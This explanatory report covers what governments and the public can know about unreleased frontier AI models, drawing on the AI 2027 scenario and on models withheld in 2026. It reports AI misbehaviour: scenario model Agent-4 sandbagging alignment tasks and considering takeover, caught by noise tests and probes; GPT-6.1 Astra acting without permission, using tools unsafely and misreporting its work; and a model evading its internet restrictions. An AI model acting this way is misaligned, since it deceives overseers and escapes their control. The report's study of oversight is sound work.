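# Information gaps between frontier AI labs, governments and the public during an AI race

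## What outsiders can and cannot see of a frontier lab

A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest current capability. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI are usually included. These companies use their newest models internally before releasing them to customers, so for weeks or months their staff know things about the state of the technology that governments, customers and outside researchers do not. Competition widens this gap because a leading lab has reasons to keep quiet about how far ahead it is. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes an extreme case in which the best systems are used only inside the company that built them. Outsiders' chance of learning about a dangerous system in time to act depends first on what they can see.

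### Internal deployment, release and capability lag

Internal deployment means that a company uses a model it built without giving customers or the public access to it. This definition follows *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) adds that the system must already be doing useful work, which excludes tools that engineers are still building.

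In a restricted release, a company makes a model available only to chosen outside organisations. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with a model called Mythos, through its Project Glasswing programme. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* puts the number of partners at roughly 50.

Capability lag is the time between when a lab first has a capability and when a given outsider can use or test it. It varies by outsider, so a Glasswing partner had a shorter lag than a small software firm outside the programme. Firm figures are scarce, and Stix and colleagues could find only a handful of cases. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it in March 2023. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. The Anthropic claim rests on that one person's word, and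 the public learned of both lags only after they had ended.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines internal deployment as the use of any model for privileged tasks inside a lab, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can buy the same model. It calls a model that nobody outside the lab can use "unreleased". This broad definition is reasonable because a model on general sale may still run inside the lab with permissions no customer has, and outsiders learn little about that from using the public version. But a narrower definition, limited to models that only the lab can use, is more useful for studying who knows what, because outsiders start to learn about a model for themselves when it is released.

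### Four gaps

Gaps in a government's knowledge of a lab matter because the government could order the lab to act. The public has no such power, though people who knew more could patch their own software, move their money or press their representatives. When a lab shows a model to officials in confidence, the government learns more but the public does not. This distinction came up in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Those who predicted "internal" models generally meant models that the public could not use, and did not necessarily mean that government agencies would lack access too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the knowledge of both the public and policymakers as limited, particularly about systems that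 companies use only themselves.

Governments also differ in what they can see. Project Glasswing served mainly large American firms, and Anthropic's terms barred Chinese and Russian ones. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of the programme, concludes that if labs keep releasing models first to selected firms in selected countries, a country's software security will depend on its access to such models as well as on its ability to build them. A friendly government with no frontier lab of its own likewise depends on what foreign companies choose to show it.

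Information gaps also exist inside the company, where either leadership or staff may know more. Stix and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to an internal model: the whole company, selected teams, or a few people such as the chief executive and the board. In the narrowest case, most employees may know hardly more than outsiders do, and so may be unable to raise the alarm. But staff who work with a model every day may also know of problems that executives have not grasped. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026) relays an Axios report of 24 November, based on more than two dozen anonymous sources, in which several employees of frontier companies said that executives had lost touch with the gravity of the risks. It may also be that both groups have the same information and disagree about how serious the risks are.

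### Why release informs people and internal use does not

Once a model is on sale, outsiders learn about it even if the lab tells them nothing. Customers complain when it fails, independent researchers test it and publish what they find, journalists write about it, and competitors compare it with their own models. None of this happens with internal deployment, as Kwon and Casper point out, and information gets out only when the company or an employee releases it. Kwon and Casper compare the two kinds of deployment on configuration, access and applications.

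Companies normally train the models they offer customers to refuse harmful requests, and add content filters and limits on use. Internally, they often run "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. They may also give an internal model permissions that no customer's version has, such as reading the company's code, writing experimental code or starting training runs.

Employees and customers also have different access to a lab's models. Customers use a model through a metered and logged interface, separated from the company's data and infrastructure. Some employees can rewrite the standing instructions that shape the model's behaviour, change the tools it connects to, or set it to direct other AI systems with little human supervision. Inside the company, the model may also analyse detailed records of users' behaviour, or design experiments and write code for its successor.

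A test of the public version does not establish what the internal version can do, even when both come from the same underlying model. Outsiders can mostly only guess how large the difference is in practice. Stix and colleagues admit that their account of internal safeguards and permissions is speculative because they lack evidence. In other dangerous industries, regulators get information before a product reaches the market. Kwon and Casper point out that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and that drug companies submit trial protocols to the regulator before testing begins.

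Charnock and colleagues write that an outsider would need to know how far the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones, whether the models run without human steering for minutes or for days, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Labs volunteer some of this information. Anthropic reported that its staff had become four times as productive, on average, with a preview version of Mythos, and OpenAI reported that its researchers had used Codex, its coding system, to monitor and debug the training run for new Codex releases. Readers have little to check such statements against. However, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave one outside body, the non-profit AI model evaluator METR, access to their most capable internal models in 2026, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

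### Why a race widens the gap

The most valuable use of a model that can do AI research may well be AI research. Stix and colleagues argue that researchers are the scarcest and most expensive labour a lab employs, so a company that could automate them might gain more by running the model itself than by selling access to it. The leading company would then extend its lead. Computing power is also scarce, so serving customers leaves fewer chips for experiments. One researcher told Field and colleagues that $100,000 of computing might be worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. Scarce computing came up as a reason not to release such a model in 10 of their 25 interviews, and the risk of helping competitors came up in 12.

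Releasing a model directly helps competitors, who can then question it and train a cheaper model on its answers, a technique called distillation. A model can also be stolen by copying its weights, the numbers that training produces. *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, by Acharya and Delaney, describes internal systems as a prime target for sophisticated thieves, including states, which gives a lab a reason not to advertise what it holds. The lab must still guard the weights, but the race discourages this because, as Kwon and Casper note, isolating machines from the internet and strictly controlling staff access cost money and slow the work down.

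Labs also have a public-spirited reason to withhold models. A model that finds software flaws can help attackers, and a restricted release gives defenders a head start. The Glasswing study found that access to the model let defenders remove flaws before attackers used them, which is evidence that restricting release can work, though it does not remove the danger. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that possessing a powerful model puts the public at risk, because it could be stolen or misused by employees, and that society probably does not want a few individuals deciding in secret how to use it. An Anthropic spokesperson similarly told Axios in November 2026 that keeping a model secret does not make it safe.

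Outsiders struggle to tell these motives apart. In April, Big Technology asked whether the talk of danger around Mythos was marketing, or a cover story for a shortage of computing power. Either a shortage of chips or worry about hackers could lead a lab to release the model to only fifty partners.

### Why labs release anyway

Financial pressure came up in 10 of Field and colleagues' interviews as a reason for labs to keep releasing models, since they must keep raising money and investors want to see revenue grow. One interviewee, a startup founder, thought this pressure makes secrecy less likely than people assume. If a lab withholds a model while a rival releases one, customers can switch to the rival. Recruitment probably also encourages openness, because good researchers want to work where the best models are, and before joining they can judge that mainly by what a company releases or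 publishes. In seven interviews, people raised the possibility that government would step in to prevent secrecy. In four, they mentioned the value that outside experts can find in fields the lab knows little about, and in three, the difficulty of keeping secrets when employees change jobs, spies are at work and rivals make the same discoveries.

The interviewees still tended to expect secrecy. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research in-house, and a fifth expected labs to release them. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of 25, for the looser prediction that companies or governments would increasingly reserve such systems for themselves. Only 25 of the 182 invited researchers agreed to talk, so their reasons are more informative than the head count.

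A lab can release a weaker model while keeping a stronger one, and this seems to be roughly what happened in late 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). A week later, sources cited by Infobae described unreleased models at both OpenAI and Anthropic as much more capable than anything available to users. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, drawing on the same Axios report, mentions that companies might also offer advanced systems only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. Frequent releases are therefore poor evidence that the gap between released and unreleased models is small.

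### From noticing to acting

An outsider can stop a dangerous system only if someone inside notices the danger, the information reaches an authority, and the authority understands it and acts. Any of these steps can fail. Stix and colleagues warn that a lab may discover what its model can do only after something has gone wrong in daily use. Kwon and Casper observe that whistleblowing, an employee's reporting of danger or wrongdoing, depends on insiders who recognise a problem, understand why it matters to regulators and accept the risk to their careers. An agency that receives a summary may lack the data or the specialists to judge it. Under some of the American and European rules that Kwon and Casper examine, officials can obtain detailed material only by requesting it, so they must already know what to ask for and whom to ask.

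Each step takes time, and the delays add up:

time to oversight = time to notice + time to reach an authority + time to understand + time to act

Oversight comes in time only if this sum is shorter than the time to harm, with both counted from the day the capability or incident arises inside the lab. The sum is this report's own simplification, meant to show how much of the delay comes from each step. No agency measures it, the steps can overlap in practice, and nobody knows the time to harm in advance.

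In a hypothetical case, a model inside a lab becomes able on day 0 to break into the software that runs power grids. Testers notice after 20 days, and managers and lawyers take another 15 to inform an agency. The agency's engineers need 30 days to obtain access and reproduce the result, and its lawyers need another 25 to issue an order restricting the model. Time to oversight is 90 days. If thieves copy the weights and use them on day 60, the order comes 30 days late. Instant reporting would save only 15 days, so the order would still come too late. If the agency already had engineers in the building, they would hear of the result when the testers did and could confirm it in 5 days. The total would fall to 50 days, and the order would come 10 days before the thieves used the weights.

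Faster research could shorten the time to harm without shortening these delays; the agency's lawyers, for example, would presumably still need 25 days. Stix and colleagues consider a hypothetical in which algorithms improve threefold a year, meaning that after a year the same performance takes a third of the computing to train. An AI system put to work on research then raises the yearly factor from 3 to 9. At that rate, a year's progress at the old pace takes six months, because 9<sup>1/2</sup> = 3. (They call this tripling the rate of progress; measured by how long a given advance takes, it is a doubling.) A six-month capability lag, which used to hide half a year's progress from outsiders, would now hide a full year's progress at the old pace.

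## The AI 2027 scenario, month by month: who knows what

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story about OpenBrain, an imaginary American lab that stands for whichever company leads. OpenBrain's rivals are 3 to 9 months behind, and its main Chinese competitor is called DeepCent. Five people wrote the story: Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who turned the others' forecasts into readable prose. In 2021, Kokotajlo had published a forecast of the years up to 2026. OpenAI hired him a year later, which limited how much he could speculate in public, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He broke with the company in mid-2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to write the sequel. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis, and took comments from more than 100 people.

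AI 2027 is a prediction and does not recommend the choices in it. In November 2025 the authors added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at all mental work). Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI as likely as not, were somewhat later. When the scenario came out, Lifland's median for an AI that could do all of a lab's coding was already 2030. The authors consider the story up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest, and think the events of 2027 could plausibly run five times slower or faster. The order in which people find out matters more for this section than the exact year.

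### From January to October 2027

In January OpenBrain has Agent-2, a model that triples the pace of its research on algorithms. The safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to break into servers, copy itself and avoid detection. OpenBrain cites this danger when it decides not to release the model, but it also wants Agent-2 for its own research. The scenario's footnotes add that further training is still producing gains, so there is no particular need for a product yet, and that a few months often pass between an internal result and a release anyway.

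According to the same footnotes, 200 people at OpenBrain and 50 officials know what Agent-2 can do. Of the 200, 140 work on making models more capable and 10 on alignment, the attempt to give models the goals their makers intend. The officials include 15 at the White House and 5 at the government's AI safety institute. AI 2027 calls the whole group the silo, and several of its members are spying for China.

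In February, OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the safety institute. It does so out of self-interest, because only the executive branch can still stop the company and officials might find out anyway. AI 2027 predicts that Congress and the courts would be too slow and too poorly informed to intervene. The officials care most about Agent-2's skill at hacking. The President considers options as drastic as nationalising OpenBrain but settles for stricter security terms in its defence contract. China then steals the model's weights, which gives it a working copy of a system that the American public knows nothing about.

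By May, the President and his advisers have seen an early version of Agent-3, which writes code better, faster and more cheaply than any human. Britain has not seen it, even though OpenBrain had promised to share models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment. OpenBrain defined deployment as external, so the promise doesn't cover its best models, which it uses only in-house. The European Union is equally uninformed.

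Also in May, OpenBrain's defence contract now requires security clearances, and the company sidelines or fires some foreigners, some people with suspect politics and some who sympathise with AI safety. It fears that the safety sympathisers might become whistleblowers. This measure against leaks to China therefore removes some of the people most likely to warn the public, but one spy remains on the staff and information continues to reach Beijing.

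The public first sees these capabilities in July, when rival American labs release models almost as good as the coder OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain responds by announcing that it has achieved AGI and releasing Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of Agent-3. Outside evaluators get the model a week before its release. One of them retrains it on published data about biological weapons, and it then produces what look like effective instructions for amateurs, but OpenBrain releases it anyway. Its safeguards are hard to bypass, so terrorists can do little with it while it stays on the company's servers. But the government believes that if terrorists obtained the weights, there is a significant chance that the model could destroy civilisation.

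In August the White House gives limited access to Agent-3 to its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, including Britain. In September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research. In October a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* an internal memo warning that Agent-4 may be working against the company.

Each lag in the table starts from the month the model first appears inside OpenBrain. The story gives few exact days, so the figures are rough.

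| Month (2027) | Audience | What they get | Channel | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 200 OpenBrain staff and 50 officials | Knowledge of Agent-2 | Membership of the silo | None |
| February | National Security Council, Defense Department, US safety institute | Presentation of Agent-2 | OpenBrain | 1 month |
| February | Chinese government | Agent-2's weights | Theft | 1 month |
| May | President and advisers | Early version of Agent-3 | Briefing | 2 months at most |
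| July | Rival American labs | Models close to OpenBrain's January coder | Their own research | 6 months |
| July | Outside evaluators | Agent-3-mini | Access a week before release | 4 months |
| July | Public | Agent-3-mini | Release | 4 months |
| August | Britain and other Five Eyes allies | Limited use of Agent-3 | White House decision | 5 months |
| October | Public, Congress, other governments | News of Agent-4 and the doubts about it | Leak | 1 month |

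The four-month lag understates how far behind the public is, because Agent-3-mini is weaker than Agent-3 and OpenBrain never releases Agent-2 in this period. From January to July, customers have only versions of Agent-1. The public's shortest lag of the year comes from the leak, but nobody can test a model by reading about it in a newspaper. China, the country that the secrecy is meant to keep out, has Agent-2 six months before Britain can use anything comparable from OpenBrain.

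### How much progress a lag hides

The faster a lab's research goes, the more progress a lag of a given length hides:

hidden progress = lag × pace of progress

The scenario measures pace with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster research on algorithms goes with AI help than without it. In June 2027 the multiplier is 10. Algorithms account for only about half of ordinary AI progress, however. The other half comes from more computing power, and OpenBrain's computing power is still growing at the normal rate. Overall progress therefore speeds up by

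½ × 10 + ½ × 1 = 5.5

which the authors give as about 5. An outsider with a six-month lag at that pace is missing

6 months × 5 = 30 months

of ordinary progress. An agency that was used to being half a year behind, and had learned to live with it, would now be two and a half years behind by its old measure, without any change in how often the lab reported to it.

The 30-month figure is right only if June's pace lasts for the whole lag. In the scenario, the multiplier climbs from 3 in January to 4 in March and 10 in June. If each value holds until the next one, the first half of the year contains 3 + 3 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 10 = 28 months of algorithmic progress, or about 17 months of progress overall. An official who had heard nothing since New Year would be that far behind at the end of June. The multiplier then reaches 25 in August and 50 in September, so by the same method the four months from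 June to September contain about four years of ordinary progress.

All of this depends on the assumed multiplier. In early 2026 the scenario puts it at 1.5, which makes overall progress only 1.25 times as fast as normal. A six-month lag then hides seven and a half months of progress at the normal pace, not much more than six. AI Futures Project (2026) later said that *AI 2027* had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025, because it came out before a METR study that found AI tools slowing programmers down. By late 2025, it said, the speed-up was about what *AI 2027* had assumed for early 2025. This lower starting point does not rule out a multiplier of 10, but the June figure is an assumption about the future rather than a measurement.

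A month of ordinary progress means what human researchers would have achieved in a month, and they too would eventually run out of easy discoveries. The authors give the example of a field that humans would exhaust in five to ten years. With a multiplier of 100, AI systems would exhaust it in 18 to 37 days and then slow down. Thirty hidden months therefore measures how much research has been done, but doesn't show whether that research has produced something dangerous.

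### What the leak changes

The memo that reaches the newspaper is based on three kinds of evidence. Agent-3, which OpenBrain uses to test its successor, finds that Agent-4 does better at some alignment tasks when testers add random noise to its workings. Noise should make a model worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 had been trying to do those tasks badly. Probes, detectors trained on examples of bad behaviour, also indicate that copies of Agent-4 are thinking about deception and AI takeover during unrelated work. Finally, experiments on models that OpenBrain deliberately made untrustworthy show that the company's methods could not reliably find or remove such a fault.

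OpenBrain's safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3, but its evidence is circumstantial, DeepCent is two months behind, and the company is not convinced. Only a month or two earlier, OpenBrain had assured the President that its systems were fully obedient.

The leak breaks the political deadlock. Congress subpoenas executives, officials and members of the alignment team. European leaders accuse the United States of creating a rogue AI, and several governments, including China's, call for a pause. The White House expands its contract with OpenBrain to set up an Oversight Committee of government employees and company leaders. The White House also considers replacing the company's chief executive, but drops the idea when employees protest.

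The committee then hears much the same argument as the company did. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Other researchers and executives reply that probes often raise false alarms, and that a pause would give away the American lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or reached a last-minute treaty. The chief executive proposes more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at nearly full speed. The story then splits into two endings, one in which OpenBrain races on and people lose control of the AI, and another in which it slows down and they keep control.

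Oversight arrives impressively fast. Agent-4 exists in September, and by October a committee has power over it. But with a multiplier of 50, OpenBrain does about 50 months' worth of algorithmic research in a single month, so the committee faces a company whose research has advanced by about four years' worth since the alarm. The whistleblower gets information to an authority sooner, but understanding Agent-4 still takes as long as it did before, and the committee has at most two months to do it before OpenBrain loses its lead over DeepCent.

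Earlier disclosure might have helped in a way that a leak could not, by giving outside researchers access to Agent-3 in the spring and months to work on detecting sabotage before anyone had to decide about Agent-4. Kokotajlo does not regard a rescue at this stage as something to plan for, and in an interview with Rodriguez he called the slowdown ending a "terrifying path".

### Kokotajlo's argument against building AGI in secret

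Kokotajlo (2025) argued directly for disclosure in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published on 18 April, about two weeks after the scenario. He guessed that labs typically have a new capability for 3 to 9 months before announcing it to the public. OpenAI held GPT-4 for six months, the middle of that range. He expects leaders to try to keep AGI secret for longer, because they will fear a public backlash, harder competition and being shut down.

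He expects them to tell the White House nonetheless, because doing so protects the lab. If the President knows nothing and an employee speaks out, the President may close the project. If the President has known about it from the start and been told that the technology must be kept from China, he will see the employee as a traitor. Disclosure to officials therefore doesn't always improve oversight. The scenario's leak succeeds because it goes to a newspaper, and so reaches Congress, the public and foreign governments, none of whom had a part in keeping the secret.

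Kokotajlo then makes two arguments against secrecy, the first being that it makes mistakes more likely. A few dozen people would have to work out whether the AI could be trusted, and a similarly small group would decide which of their worries to take seriously. The White House would hesitate to bring in outside experts because any of them might leak. Before the first atomic test, Manhattan Project physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they settled the question with calculations. An AGI project would face similarly serious disputes but have much less information to base calculations on. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a misaligned superhuman AI that the people in charge believe is aligned.

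His other argument applies even if the AI works as intended. The few people who controlled it could use it to take over the government, or just to avoid being held to account for risks they had taken earlier. He no longer thinks the problem is solved if well-meaning people build it first, because they would be tempted too.

He used to oppose openness because he thought that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder, and that whoever cut corners would win. He changed his mind because he came to think that rivals will race about as hard as they can in any case, and that the Chinese government will find out regardless of what the American public is told. The Manhattan Project's leaders kept it secret from Congress, partly for fear of losing its funding, but the Soviet Union found out about it anyway.

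He does not want labs to publish the weights. The essay, on the AI Futures Project blog, proposes that once a lab's models reach a set score on certain tests, the lab should

- post the best results of its internal models on a public leaderboard;
- give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it still uses internally;
- publish a safety case, a document explaining why it believes it is not endangering the public, and let employees criticise it online without prior approval.

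He estimates this would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower on the problem. He concedes that the same small group would still make the decisions, but more people would be watching it.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that rivals cannot be made to race harder. The Soviet comparison supports it for states with good spies, but American competitors have no such spies, and they could learn from a leaderboard of a rival's achievements which research was worth funding. Giving 10,000 people access would also give a competitor more chances to train a model on the answers, even with monitoring. Kokotajlo says he is not confident, and is surer of the diagnosis than of any particular remedy. His case against secrecy itself seems stronger than his case for these measures, because a small group could fool itself however rivals respond.

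### Would a lab keep its best model to itself?

An obvious objection to the scenario is that labs need money, which Field and colleagues' interviewees gave as a reason to expect releases. OpenBrain's 2026 revenue is $35 billion, and its computing alone costs $40 billion.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain sells Agent-1, then Agent-1-mini, then Agent-3-mini, and also has the Defense Department as a customer. According to the footnotes, it designs Agent-3-mini to need little computing power, so that serving the public doesn't take capacity away from research. A lab can therefore make sales while keeping its best model secret, provided that its second-best model beats whatever its rivals are selling. This argument is good as far as it goes, but outsiders can still learn something about the secret model by studying its weaker relative. In the scenario, evaluators learn about the bioweapons risk this way.

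The reply depends heavily on the size of the lead. If a rival can match the hidden model in a few weeks, a lab that withholds it loses customers and gains very little. A commenter on *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued along these lines. The commenter expected AI that could speed up its own development to have enormous market value and attract a lot of competition, and doubted that progress would come in a sudden jump that one isolated group could keep to itself.

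*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the leading American labs were 0 to 2 months apart at the end of 2025, not the 3 to 9 months the scenario had imagined. A close race gives any one lab more to lose by withholding a model, and it lets outsiders judge the state of the art from whichever lab releases most. But it also leaves less time for caution, and several labs could still hold back their best models at once. Labs did withhold models in 2026, which shows that secrecy does not require a long lead.

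Kokotajlo allows that the premise could also fail if, for instance, training an AGI required learning from millions of conversations with customers, which a lab could hardly hide. He expects secrecy to be feasible, but writes that he would be glad to be wrong. In the scenario, algorithmic secrets simple enough to pass on in conversation also leak, because OpenBrain's employees go to parties and share houses with people from other labs. These secrets reach competitors and spies, who know what to listen for, much sooner than they reach a regulator.

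Of the other predictions, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the qualitative ones to be on track, and estimated that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Averaging over the individual predictions gives 75 per cent, but 7 of the 15 concern computing power, which they thought gave that subject too much weight. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, rose surprisingly slowly, according to the copy of the post on the AI Futures Project blog; the scenario had predicted 85 per cent by mid-2025. These results don't test the prediction about secrecy, because OpenBrain does not start to withhold Agent-2 until January 2027.

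The slower pace does give outsiders more time to prepare. In the scenario, the run from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes up most of 2027. At 65 per cent of the predicted speed, it would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff. As of February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding was 2029, with superintelligence about a year later. Lifland's was the early 2030s, with superintelligence about two years later.

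## Models withheld from the public in 2026, and how large the gap was

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain first withholds a model from the public in January 2027. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview nine months earlier, in April 2026. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. In the summer and autumn of 2026, both companies produced new mathematics with models that nobody outside the companies could use. Only the Mythos case has a nearly complete set of dates.

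### Claude Mythos Preview

Most of the dates come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document it published with the model to report its capabilities, tests and risks. During training, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be unusually capable. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour review of a model's alignment before letting staff use it widely, to get assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. Staff began using an early version on 24 February.

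Anthropic's tests then showed that the model could find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The company decided against a general release. On 7 April it announced the model, published the system card and gave the Glasswing partners access for cybersecurity work only.

Some outsiders had tested the model by then, including METR in March. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, and some unnamed government organisations also had access to it before release, but Anthropic gives no dates for their tests. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, and its system card came out on 9 June.

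| Audience | What they got | Date (2026) | Days after first internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff | An early version | 24 February | 0 |
| METR | The model, for testing | March | 5 to 35 |
| Epoch AI, government organisations | The model, for testing | By 7 April | 42 at most |
| Glasswing partners | The model, for cyber defence | 7 April | 42 |
| Public | News of the model and its system card | 7 April | 42 |
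| Public | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 105 |

The public heard about the model after six weeks and could use a similar one after fifteen. Kokotajlo had guessed that labs typically hold a capability for 3 to 9 months before announcing it, so this announcement came sooner than his estimate. During those six weeks, though, Anthropic's latest Risk Report (its regular public assessment of the dangers from its models) covered nothing more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, a weaker model.

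The true lags are somewhat longer than the table shows, since the model must have had some of its abilities before 24 February. The lag in the last row also depends on what counts as the same capability. Anthropic wrote in April that it was developing safeguards for later models on general release. If those safeguards stop customers from using the models to break into software, the public's lag for that ability has not ended.

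Early access also didn't guarantee a thorough test. In an outside evaluation described by Anthropic, an early version of Mythos Preview found four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning problem, while Opus 4.6 had found two. But Mythos Preview had too little time for its experiments, so Anthropic treats the result as a minimum.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI was releasing models quickly when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. It had launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and the GPT-6 Sol and Luna models later that month, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*. It planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October. It dropped the plan on 28 September, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, citing a Wall Street Journal report.

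Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in tests it carried on with tasks without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the Journal did not identify them. The model had also become less likely to give up on a hard task. Jain described this as a trade-off, because a model that persists through obstacles may also override limits the user has set.

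The reports give the date of the decision to shelve the model but not the date staff first used it, so it is unclear when the lag began. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. If that model can do everything GPT-6.1 Astra could, the public's lag was 50 days plus however long OpenAI had GPT-6.1 Astra before 28 September. The public still learned that GPT-6.1 Astra existed, and roughly what was wrong with it, before the month in which it would have gone on sale.

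OpenAI had at least one other unreleased model at the time. On 20 September an internal research model got around the restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI said the model was not GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Mint.

### The mathematics models

Anthropic described results from an unreleased Claude in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (10 August 2026). An employee who is not a mathematician had asked a research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the pattern of the prime numbers. The hypothesis is that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. Mathematicians had already proved that at least 41.6 per cent of them do. Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. It then directed about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half, while the employee mostly sent messages such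 as "keep going". This work raised the proven minimum to 67.2 per cent.

Two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper at short notice. Another employee and Claude also wrote a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, the result seems solid but did not bring a proof of the hypothesis any closer. Anthropic also didn't expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof.

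On 20 November, 102 days after that post, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released what he believed was a proof of the hypothesis, found with Claude. Hardly anyone who read Anthropic's post in August would have expected a proof by Christmas. The forecast about the August techniques may still have been right, since Alpöge's note, which Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) quotes at length, describes a long chain of "theta lifts" as the decisive step.

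No outside expert had reviewed the proof when Alpöge announced it, as The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math’s greatest riddle* (2026). A day later, the volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof in the Lean community blog post *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the 17 million lines of code. Two separate tools confirmed that the final theorem was the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib states it, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. The certification does not cover the more general version of the hypothesis that Alpöge says he has also proved.

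Nobody yet understands the proof. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told the Associated Press that because the proof had passed a computer check, it would very likely satisfy him too, but that he still had to do the work (*Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*). The Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided by early December whether to award its $1 million prize for a solution, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The institute's rules require publication and then two years of scrutiny.

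Alpöge's announcement did not name the version of Claude he had used, as IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* noted. It was an unreleased research version, according to later press reports, including Mills's *AI employees sound alarm* (2026), the November Axios report based on employees' accounts. Anthropic declined to comment when Eisenstadt and Metz asked about the proof for *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*.

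Alpöge announced the result five days after it was reached. He wrote that everything came together on Sunday 15 November, that he messaged the chief executive that night about announcing it, and that there was "a constraint to respect". He did not say what the constraint was, but Anthropic's shares began trading that Thursday and he published on the Friday. So people who bought shares on the first day probably did not know that the company's software had helped to settle one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

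OpenAI's claims are less settled. In September it announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts from the same model, many with Lean proofs, and warned that the results without them could contain errors. Mathematicians think the Navier–Stokes proof appears correct but have not fully vetted it, according to AFP's *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Credit is also disputed. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on the problem, and Buckmaster complained that OpenAI took the same route after hearing that rivals were close, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). OpenAI denies wrongdoing.

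### Measuring the gap in days

The simplest way to measure capability lag is to count days. For most of the models withheld in 2026, this gives only a minimum.

| Model | Lab had it by | Public learned of it | Public could use its equal | Public's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February | 7 April | 9 June, with Fable 5 | 105 days |
| Claude research version (zeta zeros) | 10 August | 10 August | Unknown | Unknown |
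| OpenAI mathematics model | September | September | Not by 24 November | At least 55 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | 28 September | 17 November at the earliest | At least 50 days |
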